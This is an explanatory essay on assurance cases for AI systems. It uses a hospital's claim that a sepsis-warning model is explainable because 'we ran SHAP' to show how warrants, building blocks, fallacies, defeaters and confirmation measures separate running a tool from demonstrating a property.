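# When running a tool stands in for demonstrating a property in AI assurance cases

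## Assurance cases, and the step from running a tool to claiming a property

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear reactors and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of machine-learning systems now write assurance cases too.

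Suppose a hospital wants to install a model that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's assurance file claims that "the system is explainable", and the only support it gives is "we ran SHAP". For a single prediction, SHAP gives each input a positive or negative number, and these numbers plus a baseline add up to the model's output. In a credit-scoring example from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), they lower an applicant's score for "good credit" from a baseline of 0.7 to 0.32.

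A doctor who sees that a high lactate reading raised a patient's score may well have learned something, but the hospital's file contains no reason to think this makes the system explainable.

The example exaggerates only a little. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) attributes SHAP's popularity to its ease of use and its ability to work with almost any kind of model. Regulation also encourages its use. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output, and *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an article in the AI assurance newsletter The Burden of Proof, describes how organisations respond to such rules by generating explanations. SHAP plots then appear in the technical documents as apparent evidence of compliance. For British hospitals, *Embedding Explainable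 AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes putting SHAP outputs directly into the hazard log and the clinical safety case.

### Where safety cases came from

Older safety laws mostly specified what to build. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. New legislation then required at least two outlets for every seam. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) places such laws at the start of the long development of assurance. At the time, assurance meant documenting that one had followed the approved methods. This approach works well for hazards that have already killed people but poorly for new ones.

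The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Each was essentially a narrative about the design and the reasons for it. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens generalized the idea, proposing that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it and that regulators should set goals but leave the methods open. After later chemical accidents at Flixborough in England, where 28 people died, and at Seveso in Italy, the European Community required hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but from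 a before-and-after figure we cannot separate the effect of the safety cases from that of other changes in those years.

The rail industry also adopted the method, partly because of accidents and partly, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Preventing avoidable harm*, because the British railways were privatised. HSJ (2013), a British health-management magazine, summed up the inquiries across these industries as finding that good outcome figures and compliance with prescriptive standards had not been enough on their own.

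In most of these regimes, the organisation that runs the hazardous operation writes the case and a regulator assesses it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls that organisation the dutyholder. Under its current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, the dutyholder owns the case and is its main user, and the people who will work from the case should help prepare it. Inspectors then judge whether it is adequate. One weakness of this arrangement is that whoever writes the case wants its argument to succeed. Rushby worries that a case written for one system may have no reviewers beyond its developers and the regulator.

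The standard cautionary example comes from defence. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage and a history of fuel leaks, and one was lost in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, later listed the circumstances around the accident. One was that outside companies had written the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5 and generated a great deal of paperwork. ONR's guide still devotes an appendix to the traps that the Nimrod case revealed. In June 2026 ONR announced a simplification of its guidance, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says one aim is to return to documents that operators actually use, rather than ones that exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. When the Health Foundation looked at bringing the method into hospitals, its *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*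 named the same danger, that a safety case could become a paper exercise or that the wrong people could write it.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Nuclear safety cases were mostly prose for their first two decades. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they required an explicit argument explaining how the evidence in the case satisfied its goals. Even then the argument could be hard to find. Rushby quotes three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 and always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to follow its reasoning.

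This work produced a vocabulary of three terms. A claim is a statement about the system or its setting that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation, measurement or experiment that someone offers in support of a claim. An argument is the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim.

A standard lists the evidence to produce but leaves out the committee's reasons for requiring it. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, note that engineers once took compliance with accepted practice to imply adequate safety, and accept that this works where technology is stable and experience is long. Civil aviation is the best example. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements, so there was a record to support the official guidelines for aircraft software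 even though they did not include their rationale. A hospital that runs SHAP on a sepsis model has no comparable record, so anyone who claims that running SHAP shows the model is explainable has to say why.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of the two dominant notations for assurance cases. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and a community of users now maintains it through the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly describes how lower claims support a higher one. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications.

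Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London consultancy where Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra worked. They took its outline from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments into claims, grounds, warrants and backing. The grounds are the particular facts someone appeals to. The warrant is the statement that must be true for those facts to support the claim, and the backing is whatever makes the warrant trustworthy, such as the validation of an engineering law. In CAE, the grounds are called "evidence", and the warrant and backing are combined under "argument".

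Rushby finds that the two notations are similar on paper, but that CAE puts more weight on the justification of each step and GSN puts more on the overall structure. This matters for the hospital's file because GSN permits an author to connect a claim directly to an item of evidence without stating the reasoning in between. CAE also permits this, but discourages it. Rushby objects to the shortcut because readers will silently supply their own reasons, which may differ from reader to reader.

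### The sepsis file as a tree

Drawn as a tree, the relevant part of the hospital's case is short:

- **Claim:** the sepsis-warning model is acceptable for use on the hospital's wards.
  - **Claim:** the system is explainable.
    - **Evidence:** "we ran SHAP".

Under SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), an author who connects a claim to an item of evidence asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. By drawing a line between the last two entries, the hospital has therefore asserted, without giving a reason, that running SHAP is enough to establish that "the system is explainable". The notation records this assertion but provides no support for it.

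The standard calls this mistake "jumping" to a solution. In its example, an author supports the claim that a plant meets its defence-in-depth requirement with only the words "plant design", so a reader cannot tell what about the design meets the requirement. The standard advises adding intermediate claims until each step is small enough to follow. Bishop and colleagues, who assess safety cases professionally, report that the link from evidence to claim is often tenuous in software cases.

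"We ran SHAP" also breaks two smaller rules. An evidence entry should make no claim of its own and should simply point to something a reviewer can open, such as a section of a report. And the claim directly above it should state plainly what that item shows. With both repairs, and with invented figures, the tree looks like this:

- **Claim:** the system is explainable.
  - *(No reason given for the step from the next line to this one.)*
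  - **Claim:** across 2,000 past admissions, SHAP gave blood lactate the largest average contribution to the model's score.
    - **Evidence:** SHAP report, section 4.

A reviewer can now check the bottom step by reading section 4. The gap has moved up a level, where it is much easier to see. It now lies between a lower claim about what an analysis found, which assurance engineers call a measured claim, and a higher claim about the property the hospital cares about, which they call a useful claim.

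### Use, result and property

It is easy to take the same step with other tools. The table compares SHAP with a fairness toolkit (software that compares a model's errors across groups of people), a red-team exercise (in which people attack a system to find its failures) and a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The figures are again invented.

| The tool was run | The tool gave this result | The system has the property |
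|---|---|---|
| Staff ran SHAP on the sepsis model | Lactate made the largest average contribution | The model is explainable |
| Staff ran a fairness toolkit on its alerts | The model missed sepsis equally often in men and women | The model is fair |
| A red team attacked the hospital's chatbot for a week | The team obtained dangerous dosing advice twice | The chatbot is safe against misuse |
| The chatbot took a medical benchmark | It scored 91%, above the pass mark of 85% | The chatbot is competent to advise patients |

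People often confuse the three columns. "We ran SHAP" belongs in the left-hand one, and it would be just as true if SHAP had turned up something alarming. If the largest contribution had come from a record that a doctor had already ordered a blood culture, a standard test when staff suspect infection, the model would largely be repeating the doctor's own suspicion. The hospital would want to know that before installing the model, but the line in the file would be the same. The problem is worse in the red-team row, where "we held a red-team exercise" sounds reassuring but the result is two successful attacks. "The model passed a benchmark" at least includes an outcome, so it belongs in the middle column.

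Evidence that someone ran a tool properly still has a place in the argument. SCSC's standard gives the example of a fault tree analysis, which uses a diagram to work out how component failures could combine into a hazard. One part of the analysis supports the claim that a hazard arises at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour, and another part supports the claim that engineers did the work to the company's standard. The second claim gives a reviewer grounds to trust the rate, but it would be odd to offer it in place of the rate.

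Inferring a property from a result takes a different kind of support. SCSC's standard lists several checks for reviewers, and three of them apply to the table. The fairness row has a problem with coverage, because equal error rates for men and women don't show how the model treats patients of different ages or ethnic groups. The benchmark row has a problem with directness, because answers to examination questions are only indirect evidence of how the model would advise a frightened patient at night. Any row can fail on relevance if the hospital tested one version of the software and installed another.

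Some papers deliberately limit what they claim from a tool's result. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, treats SHAP scores as evidence about the model, not about what causes borrowers to default. The NHS framework is less consistent. It cautiously calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", but it also relies on them to show whether a model's reasoning matches clinical logic. This second use involves a claim about a property, which needs its own warrant.

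A system can also have the property when nobody has run the tool. For example, a nurse might use a paper chart to add up points for temperature, pulse and breathing rate, and call a doctor when the total reaches five. Anyone on the ward can explain why the nurse called. Running SHAP on the sepsis model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the property the hospital wants to claim, and the argument depends entirely on the step from running SHAP to that claim.

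Before a tool's use or output can support a claim about the system, the assurance case must record details such as which version of the model the staff analysed, on which patients and with which settings. The Burden of Proof also calls for an account of what the explanation method leaves out, under what conditions its simplification is reliable, what would break those conditions, and what evidence there is that they hold now. Finally, the case needs a warrant. For the sepsis model it might read: "When SHAP scores accompany an alert, a ward doctor can tell from them why the model raised it." The hospital could test whether this is true by showing doctors real alerts.

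## The difference between what was measured and what is claimed

Assurance 2.0 is a method of writing assurance cases that requires authors to explain how they get from a measured claim to a useful one. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) as a more rigorous successor to ordinary practice in CAE and GSN. Bloomfield co-founded Adelard, the consultancy behind CAE, and Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International.

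### From "something measured" to "something useful"

Their standard example comes from aircraft software. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. For the most critical software, they need a demanding kind of coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a line of code deploys the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The engineers can then claim that they tested against the requirements and achieved MC/DC.

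*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is. A certifier wants a claim about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means. Here, that claim might be that the program has no unreachable code (instructions that can never run). The first claim supports the second because no test can exercise unreachable code, so any such code would have left a gap in the coverage.

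Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that the same coverage can also support the claim that the code has no unintended functions. This depends on where the tests came from. If engineers derived every test from the requirements, a function that nobody asked for will tend to stay unexercised and show up as a gap in coverage. If they instead looked at the code and wrote whatever tests would make it run, they could reach the same full coverage with the unwanted function still in place, so the coverage would not support the claim.

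Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's pairs of claims is closer to the hospital's file. The measured claim is "we performed a requirements review", and the useful claim is that the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour. By their standard, a measured claim should include the results, so this one is as incomplete as "we ran SHAP".

### The five building blocks

In older assurance cases, a step of the argument could take any form. Assurance 2.0 permits only five forms, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks, partly to spare authors the "bewilderment of choice". The examples in the table apply them to the sepsis model.

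| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptable for use" becomes "meets the hospital's limits on missed cases and false alarms" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list, such as parts, hazards or periods of time | A claim about the hospital becomes one claim for each ward |
| Calculation | Works out a quantity from quantities in lower claims | The wards' false alarms add up to a total for the hospital |
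| Substitution | Replaces a claim with a different one that follows from it | "The code meets its detailed design" leads to "the code meets its requirements" |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a measured claim to the evidence for it | The SHAP report supports a claim about what SHAP found |

The useful and measured claims usually meet in a substitution block, with evidence incorporation directly below it.

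In an evidence incorporation block, the claim should stay very close to the record, such as "no failures in 5,000 tests" rather than "the software is reliable". The author explains in ordinary prose why the evidence supports the claim, and may add a side-claim about provenance, meaning where the evidence came from. For tests, this side-claim has to establish that the testers ran the real product, followed a sound procedure and had a trustworthy oracle, which is whatever decides if a test has passed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest bundling the results with details of versions, tools and methods, and protecting the bundle with a cryptographic checksum so that later changes are detectable. They regard such material as data, and not yet as evidence, until someone connects it to a claim.

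Substitution involves more judgement. The lower claim attributes one property to one description of the system, and the upper claim may differ in the property, the description or both, though usually in only one. In the coverage example, both claims are about the code, and the property changes from "covered by these tests" to "free of unreachable code". The author justifies this change by citing a theory of testing. When engineers argue that software is correct against its high-level requirements because it is correct against its detailed ones, the property stays the same, and they have to show that the two sets of requirements agree.

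Bloomfield and Rushby keep the theory separate from the argument. For MC/DC, they expect the theory to explain how the method works, how to carry it out, why it is useful, what issues to consider and which claims it can support. They illustrate why they separate the two with an example from Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer. Jon, a teenager, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an argument that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for safe driving, and has nothing happening in his life that might make him drive worse than usual.

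All four sound sensible, but the father cannot tell whether they are the right four or enough. To find out, he needs someone who has studied accidents among young male drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby would have such specialists write and review the theory, while the father's argument would only cite it and show that it applies to Tim.

### Warrants, and where the idea came from

A substitution block has a lower claim S, an upper claim C and usually a side-claim W, which is the warrant. Bloomfield and Rushby require that

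W → (S → C),

where the arrow means "implies". If the warrant is true, the lower claim is enough to guarantee the upper one. This is logically equivalent to

(W and S) → C,

so the warrant is really one more premise. A step of this form is deductive, because C cannot be false when W and S are both true. Without W, the step is usually inductive at best: S makes C more likely but leaves room for it to be false.

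An author can make any step deductive by choosing a strong enough warrant. In the hospital example, "if SHAP gave lactate the largest average contribution, then the system is explainable" would make the step logically valid, even though the warrant is absurd. Stating the warrant is still better than drawing a bare line in a diagram, because it gives a reviewer a specific claim to dispute. The author must then support the warrant with evidence or further argument, or label it as an assumption.

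The term "warrant" comes from Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers Harry's birth in Bermuda as data. A listener might accept this and still ask what it has to do with nationality. The speaker replies with the warrant that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If the listener doubts that too, the speaker can point to the nationality laws, which are the warrant's backing. In Assurance 2.0, the measured claim corresponds to Toulmin's data, the side-claim to his warrant, the external theory to his backing, and the useful claim to his claim.

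Toulmin concluded only that Harry is *presumably* a British subject, because there are exceptions, such as a child of two foreign parents. Assurance 2.0 is stricter, since a deductive step must address the exceptions in its premises. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, also rejects Toulmin's more radical challenge to the idea that we can judge whether reasoning is valid separately from whether its premises are true. He thinks this challenge may have some appeal in religion or ethics, where people disagree about basic principles, but is less appropriate for engineering. He also complains that papers on assurance cases often cite Toulmin without explaining how to use his methods.

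### Where to put the armour

Bloomfield and Rushby's most vivid illustration is a famous story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. It had examined many damaged planes that returned from combat, with these results:

| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
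| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

Of the three named sections, the fuselage had the most holes per square foot, which may suggest that armour there would do most to help planes survive. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as the useful claim and look for the measured claim that should support it. A plausible candidate is that the fuselage is the most heavily damaged part, but that claim is about damage, while the useful claim is about survival. The argument needs either an inference from damage to survival or a measured claim that is also about survival.

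When we try to restate the lower claim, we notice that every plane in the sample had survived. The data show that planes can survive heavier damage to the fuselage than to any other part. Planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the sample because they had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where the returning planes had no holes.

Wald's conclusion also needs a warrant, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave unstated. The engines had about a third fewer holes per square foot than the fuselage. This points to lost planes only if enemy fire hit each section about equally often for its size. If it didn't, the engines may have had fewer holes because gunners rarely hit them.

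### The hospital's file, line by line

Comparing the wording of the claims also exposes the problem in the sepsis file. After the earlier repairs, the lower claim is that SHAP gave blood lactate the largest average contribution to the model's score across 2,000 past admissions. The upper claim is that the system is explainable, which concerns what people can understand rather than contributions to a score. The file does not specify which people or what they should understand.

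A concretion step can fill in those details: "when the model raises an alert, a ward doctor can tell why." The warrant suggested earlier was that the doctor can tell this from the SHAP scores accompanying the alert. Once both are on the page, the finding about lactate turns out to be useless. An average over 2,000 patients does not help a doctor with the patient in bed six. The claim that belongs under this warrant is that SHAP scores accompany the alerts, so the hospital has to replace its measured claim, just as the statisticians had to restate theirs. With invented figures, the argument becomes:

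| Part of the argument | Wording | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system is explainable | The useful claim |
| Useful claim | When the model raises an alert, a ward doctor can tell why | The warrant and the measured claim |
| Warrant | When SHAP scores accompany an alert, a ward doctor can tell from them why the model raised it | Nothing |
| Measured claim | In a trial of version 3.2, SHAP scores accompanied all 400 alerts | The trial log |

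There is also a smaller gap between the 400 alerts in the trial and future alerts on the wards. To close it, the hospital would have to show that it has installed version 3.2 and that the wards have the same display. This is routine work for a hospital's IT department, whereas the warrant is the substance of the whole argument and has nothing under it. A theory that could back it would have to establish:

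- what a SHAP score measures, and how closely the scores match what the model actually computes;
- why knowing each input's share of the score amounts to knowing why the model raised the alert;
- whether doctors interpret the scores correctly under the conditions of a ward, as opposed to merely finding them convincing;
- under what conditions all this holds.

The hospital had to support all of these. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate why with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace gives some support to the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which is red, but no support to the claim that the card is red. They conclude that when a claim combines several things, each needs its own support. If a survey found that doctors liked the SHAP display, that would give the hospital no reason to think the scores were accurate.

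### The error among known fallacies

Similar mistakes occur in real safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two reviewers settled on 45 fallacies across three cases. The first case was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, the second was for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and the third was a preliminary study for the whole of European airspace. The vertical-distance case contained 29 of the fallacies, and the most common type there was "using the wrong reasons", with 16 instances.

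In one part of that case, the claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the training designed for flight crews was valid. Four premises supported it, but only one concerned validity. The other three stated that someone had specified various aspects of the training, which does not show that the training was valid.

The counts are rough. All but one of the 16 "wrong reasons" came from a single inference that the case used repeatedly. One reviewer flagged it every time, while the other stopped after the first few. Partly for this reason, only four of the 29 fallacies were marked by both reviewers. The waste case had only two fallacies. Three cases cannot show how common such errors are, particularly as the researchers chose ones that non-specialists could follow.

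Greenwell and colleagues combined five general catalogues of fallacies into a list of 33 for safety engineers. The list does not include "using the wrong reasons" under that name, so it is not obvious how to classify "we ran SHAP". The classification matters because a reviewer would delete an irrelevant premise but add support to an incomplete argument.

As it stands, the hospital's line is best treated as an "irrelevant premise", since it would be true whatever SHAP had found. If the file included SHAP's results, the line would better fit "omission of key evidence", which applies when an argument lacks something it needs to be valid. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, UL Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez connect this fallacy to arguments that developers followed a standard's process, because such arguments cannot ensure that the evidence is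 sufficient for the claim.

Two more entries on the list fit. "Oversimplification" means citing evidence from a model of a system's behaviour without showing that the model corresponds to the system. SHAP's scores are a simplified account of how the sepsis model behaves, and the file contains no evidence that they match its behaviour. "Equivocation" means using one term in different senses. SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations", and a reader can easily take "SHAP produces explanations" to mean "the system is explainable". But these "explanations" are sets of numbers, and producing them doesn't show that anyone understands the system better.

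### Do the steps have to be deductive?

Deductive reasoning does not prevent equivocation. Graydon demonstrates this in *Formal Assurance Arguments* with a few lines of Prolog, a logic programming language. Given that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, Prolog proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Graydon also reexamined the fallacies in the three safety cases and found that none belonged to a strictly formal type, one that a computer could detect from the form of the argument alone.

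Graydon mainly criticizes the translation of arguments into symbolic logic. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Assurance 2.0, because authors write their claims in ordinary language and people judge each step. Another of his objections does apply. Most safety cases argue that engineers searched adequately for hazards and managed all those they found, and conclude that all hazards are under control. This argument is inductive, because an accident caused by an overlooked hazard would prove the conclusion wrong. An author could make it deductive by claiming that the engineers found *every* hazard, but Graydon objects that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

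Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, discusses the same example and accepts much of the point. He writes that every assurance case is, strictly speaking, inductive, because nobody is omniscient. But he denies that adding the claim about finding every hazard is a trick. Once the claim is in the case, reviewers know to ask which method the engineers used to find hazards, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. Graydon and Rushby therefore agree that the doubt remains but disagree about whether moving it achieves anything. Moving it helps in the hospital's case, because the doubt now concerns a claim about ward doctors that the hospital can test.

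Rushby has two further reasons for wanting deductive steps. First, assurance cases are usually too large to grasp whole, and reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time. If a step is inductive, they have to decide whether its gap is negligible or whether another part of the case deals with it. Second, he argues that nobody can estimate the size of such a gap. An inductive step would become deductive if the case's author added some missing premise. If the author knows anything about that premise, leaving it out is irresponsible, and if the author knows nothing about it, there is no way to tell how much doubt it represents.

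A more practical objection is that strictly deductive steps may be too hard to write. Rushby replied in 2015 that this may reflect how hard assurance is, in which case inductive steps only appear to make it easier. Authors can look for intermediate claims that make the steps manageable, much as mathematicians look for lemmas. He guessed that this would work better for claims that software is correct than for claims that a system is safe, and called for experiments to find out.

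The objection is much stronger for AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Engineers can aim for that with a conventional flight-control program, which people designed part by part, but a machine-learning model acquires its behaviour in training. They acknowledge that an assurance case cannot create reasons to believe in a system, and that systems using AI may lack the structure and design that could provide such reasons.

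Part of their answer is to relax the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". While developing a case, its author can mark a gap with an unsupported claim such as "something missing here". By the end, the author should have filled the gap or openly accepted it as a remaining risk, which people must judge to be small. This is hard to reconcile with Rushby's argument that nobody can estimate the size of an unknown gap. With a machine-learning model, much of what is missing may be unknown.

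The other part is to use AI only where little depends on it. Rushby describes systems in which a simple monitor checks for signs of trouble and switches control to a cruder but safer backup. The assurance case can then focus on the monitor and the backup. This works only if there is a safe backup. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected as designed, but the pilot, who was the backup, misread the situation and stalled the plane, killing everyone on board.

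On a hospital ward, the nurse's paper chart could serve as the backup, and the nurse would act on it even if the model raised no alert. The hospital could then argue, without explaining how the model works, that it would catch most cases of sepsis. It would still have no support for the claim that the system is explainable, and might do better to remove that claim from the file.

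## Weighing evidence and justifying confidence in it

The repaired sepsis argument depends on the unsupported warrant that a ward doctor can tell from the SHAP scores why the model raised an alert. If the hospital keeps its claim and looks for evidence for this warrant, it will need a way to weigh what it finds, because some of the evidence will be much stronger than the rest.

People's confidence in a claim after seeing the evidence doesn't show how much the evidence contributed, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, they may have been just as confident beforehand. A consultant who already trusts the model will still trust it after looking at a SHAP chart, even if the chart contributed nothing. Good evidence also has to distinguish between a claim and its negation, because weak evidence could fit either.

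### Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?

Confirmation measures put a number on how strongly evidence supports a claim. They use subjective probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The symbols are:

- C is the claim, ¬C is its negation (also called the counterclaim), and E is the evidence.
- P(C) is the probability someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, called the prior.
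- P(C | E) is the probability they give it after seeing the evidence, called the posterior.
- P(E | C) is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true.
- P(E | ¬C) is the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false.

The first measure comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes and compares the posterior with the prior:

Keynes = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

I. J. Good developed the second from codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War. It compares how well the claim and the counterclaim predict the evidence:

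Good = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

The third, named after John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, makes the same comparison but always lies between −1 and 1:

Kemeny–Oppenheim = [ P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C) ]

All three are positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when it counts against the claim, and zero when it makes no difference. The logarithms can use any base greater than 1, and the ones that follow use base 10.

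Now let C be "when the model raises an alert, a ward doctor can tell why", and let E be "running SHAP on the model produced a chart". SHAP works with almost any kind of model, so it will produce a chart for an explainable model and for an unexplainable one. Both P(E | C) and P(E | ¬C) are therefore 1, which gives:

Good = log (1 / 1) = 0

Kemeny–Oppenheim = (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0

Keynes's measure is also zero, because a chart that was certain to appear gives nobody a reason to change their mind. The hospital's director may be 95% confident that the system is explainable, but none of that confidence comes from "we ran SHAP".

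Compare this with a test of faithfulness, meaning how closely the SHAP scores match what the model actually computes. Here C is "the scores are faithful enough for use on the ward", and E is "the scores passed the test". Suppose, purely for illustration, that faithful scores would pass with probability 0.9 and unfaithful ones with probability 0.3. Good's measure is then log 3, or about 0.48, and Kemeny–Oppenheim is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Passing the test is real evidence, although how confident it should leave someone depends on where they started:

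| Probability before the test | Probability after a pass | Keynes | Good | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The sceptic in the top row learns a lot from the test but still thinks the scores are probably unfaithful, while the enthusiast in the bottom row ends up very confident despite learning almost nothing. Good's measure and Kemeny–Oppenheim are the same in every row because they depend only on how the test behaves, whereas Keynes's also depends on what the person believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking reviewers for more than one measure, partly because reviewers have to imagine that the claim is false to use Good's.

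*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a software example with almost the same discriminating power, also using invented probabilities. Correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software passes 33.1% of the time, partly because the oracle that judges the tests is poor. The same assumptions imply that the software was 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tested it, so passing the tests raises that probability by only one percentage point, to 99.5%.

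They then add a requirement that engineers judge the specification easy to test before testing begins, which makes a sound oracle more likely. Incorrect software now passes only 13.3% of the time, and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure rises from about 0.50 to 0.76. The final probability rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%, so someone looking at that figure alone would hardly notice how much the test had improved.

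### What a particular result can add

What SHAP finds may have some weight as evidence, even though the mere fact of running it has none. Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the model responds to the patient's condition rather than just reflecting the doctor's suspicions. A physiological measurement such as lactate might come top of SHAP's list with probability 0.8 if the claim is true, but only 0.2 if it is false, because a record of the doctor's orders would then usually come top. With these invented figures, finding lactate at the top scores 0.6 on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure.

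A critic could object that doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, so a model that repeats their suspicions might also rely on lactate. If this raises the second probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score falls to 0.14. Unfaithful SHAP scores would weaken the evidence too, since lactate might then rank first whatever the model was doing. Even at full strength, we would learn very little from the finding about whether a ward doctor can understand an alert.

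Evidence can also lose its weight because it concerns the wrong thing. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers have validated a test oracle extensively, but against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed slightly, the validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed ones, and without further information Bloomfield and Rushby put the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure at zero. Similarly, using a faithfulness test on version 3.1 of the sepsis model as evidence about version 3.2 would require checking whether anything relevant had changed.

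A second piece of evidence is worth most when it differs from the first. If E₁ is the evidence already in hand and E₂ is the new item, the laws of probability give:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side measures how much the new item boosts the claim. It is large when the new item would be surprising given only the old evidence, but much less surprising if the claim is also true. After a successful set of tests, another success is expected, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a different method, such as static analysis, which examines the code without running it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has passed one faithfulness test would usually gain more from watching doctors interpret alerts than from repeating the test on another 2,000 patients.

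None of this requires precise figures. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advocate informal judgements such as "low" or "high", but they offer a verbal scale on which "neutral" means 0.5, "confident" 0.9 and "very confident" 0.99. A move from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, a result they call "rather lukewarm".

Some people doubt that reviewers can handle probabilities at all, citing a well-known experiment about a fictional woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a kinder interpretation, that people are judging how well the description *supports* each statement, and so have a natural feel for confirmation.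 If they are right, the experiment also shows how easily people confuse support with probability, which reviewers have to keep apart.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

A low score shows that a step is weak without showing what is wrong with it. For that, assurance engineers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from one to the other. There is a name for each:

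| Defeater | What it attacks | Example from the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim, by giving a reason to think it is false | In a trial, most ward doctors who saw the SHAP scores gave the wrong reason for the alert |
| Undermining | The evidence, by giving a reason not to trust it | Many of the 400 alerts in the trial log came from a test version of the software |
| Undercutting | The step, by giving a reason why the claim may not follow | A doctor can have the SHAP scores and still not know why the model raised the alert |

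The argument that the hospital's system is explainable because "we ran SHAP" has an undercutting defeater. The hospital did run SHAP, and the system may be explainable, but running SHAP is no reason to believe that it is. To remove the defeater, the hospital only has to repair this step, without proving in some other way that the model is explainable. A rebutting defeater is more serious, because the hospital may have to change the display, retrain the doctors or withdraw the claim.

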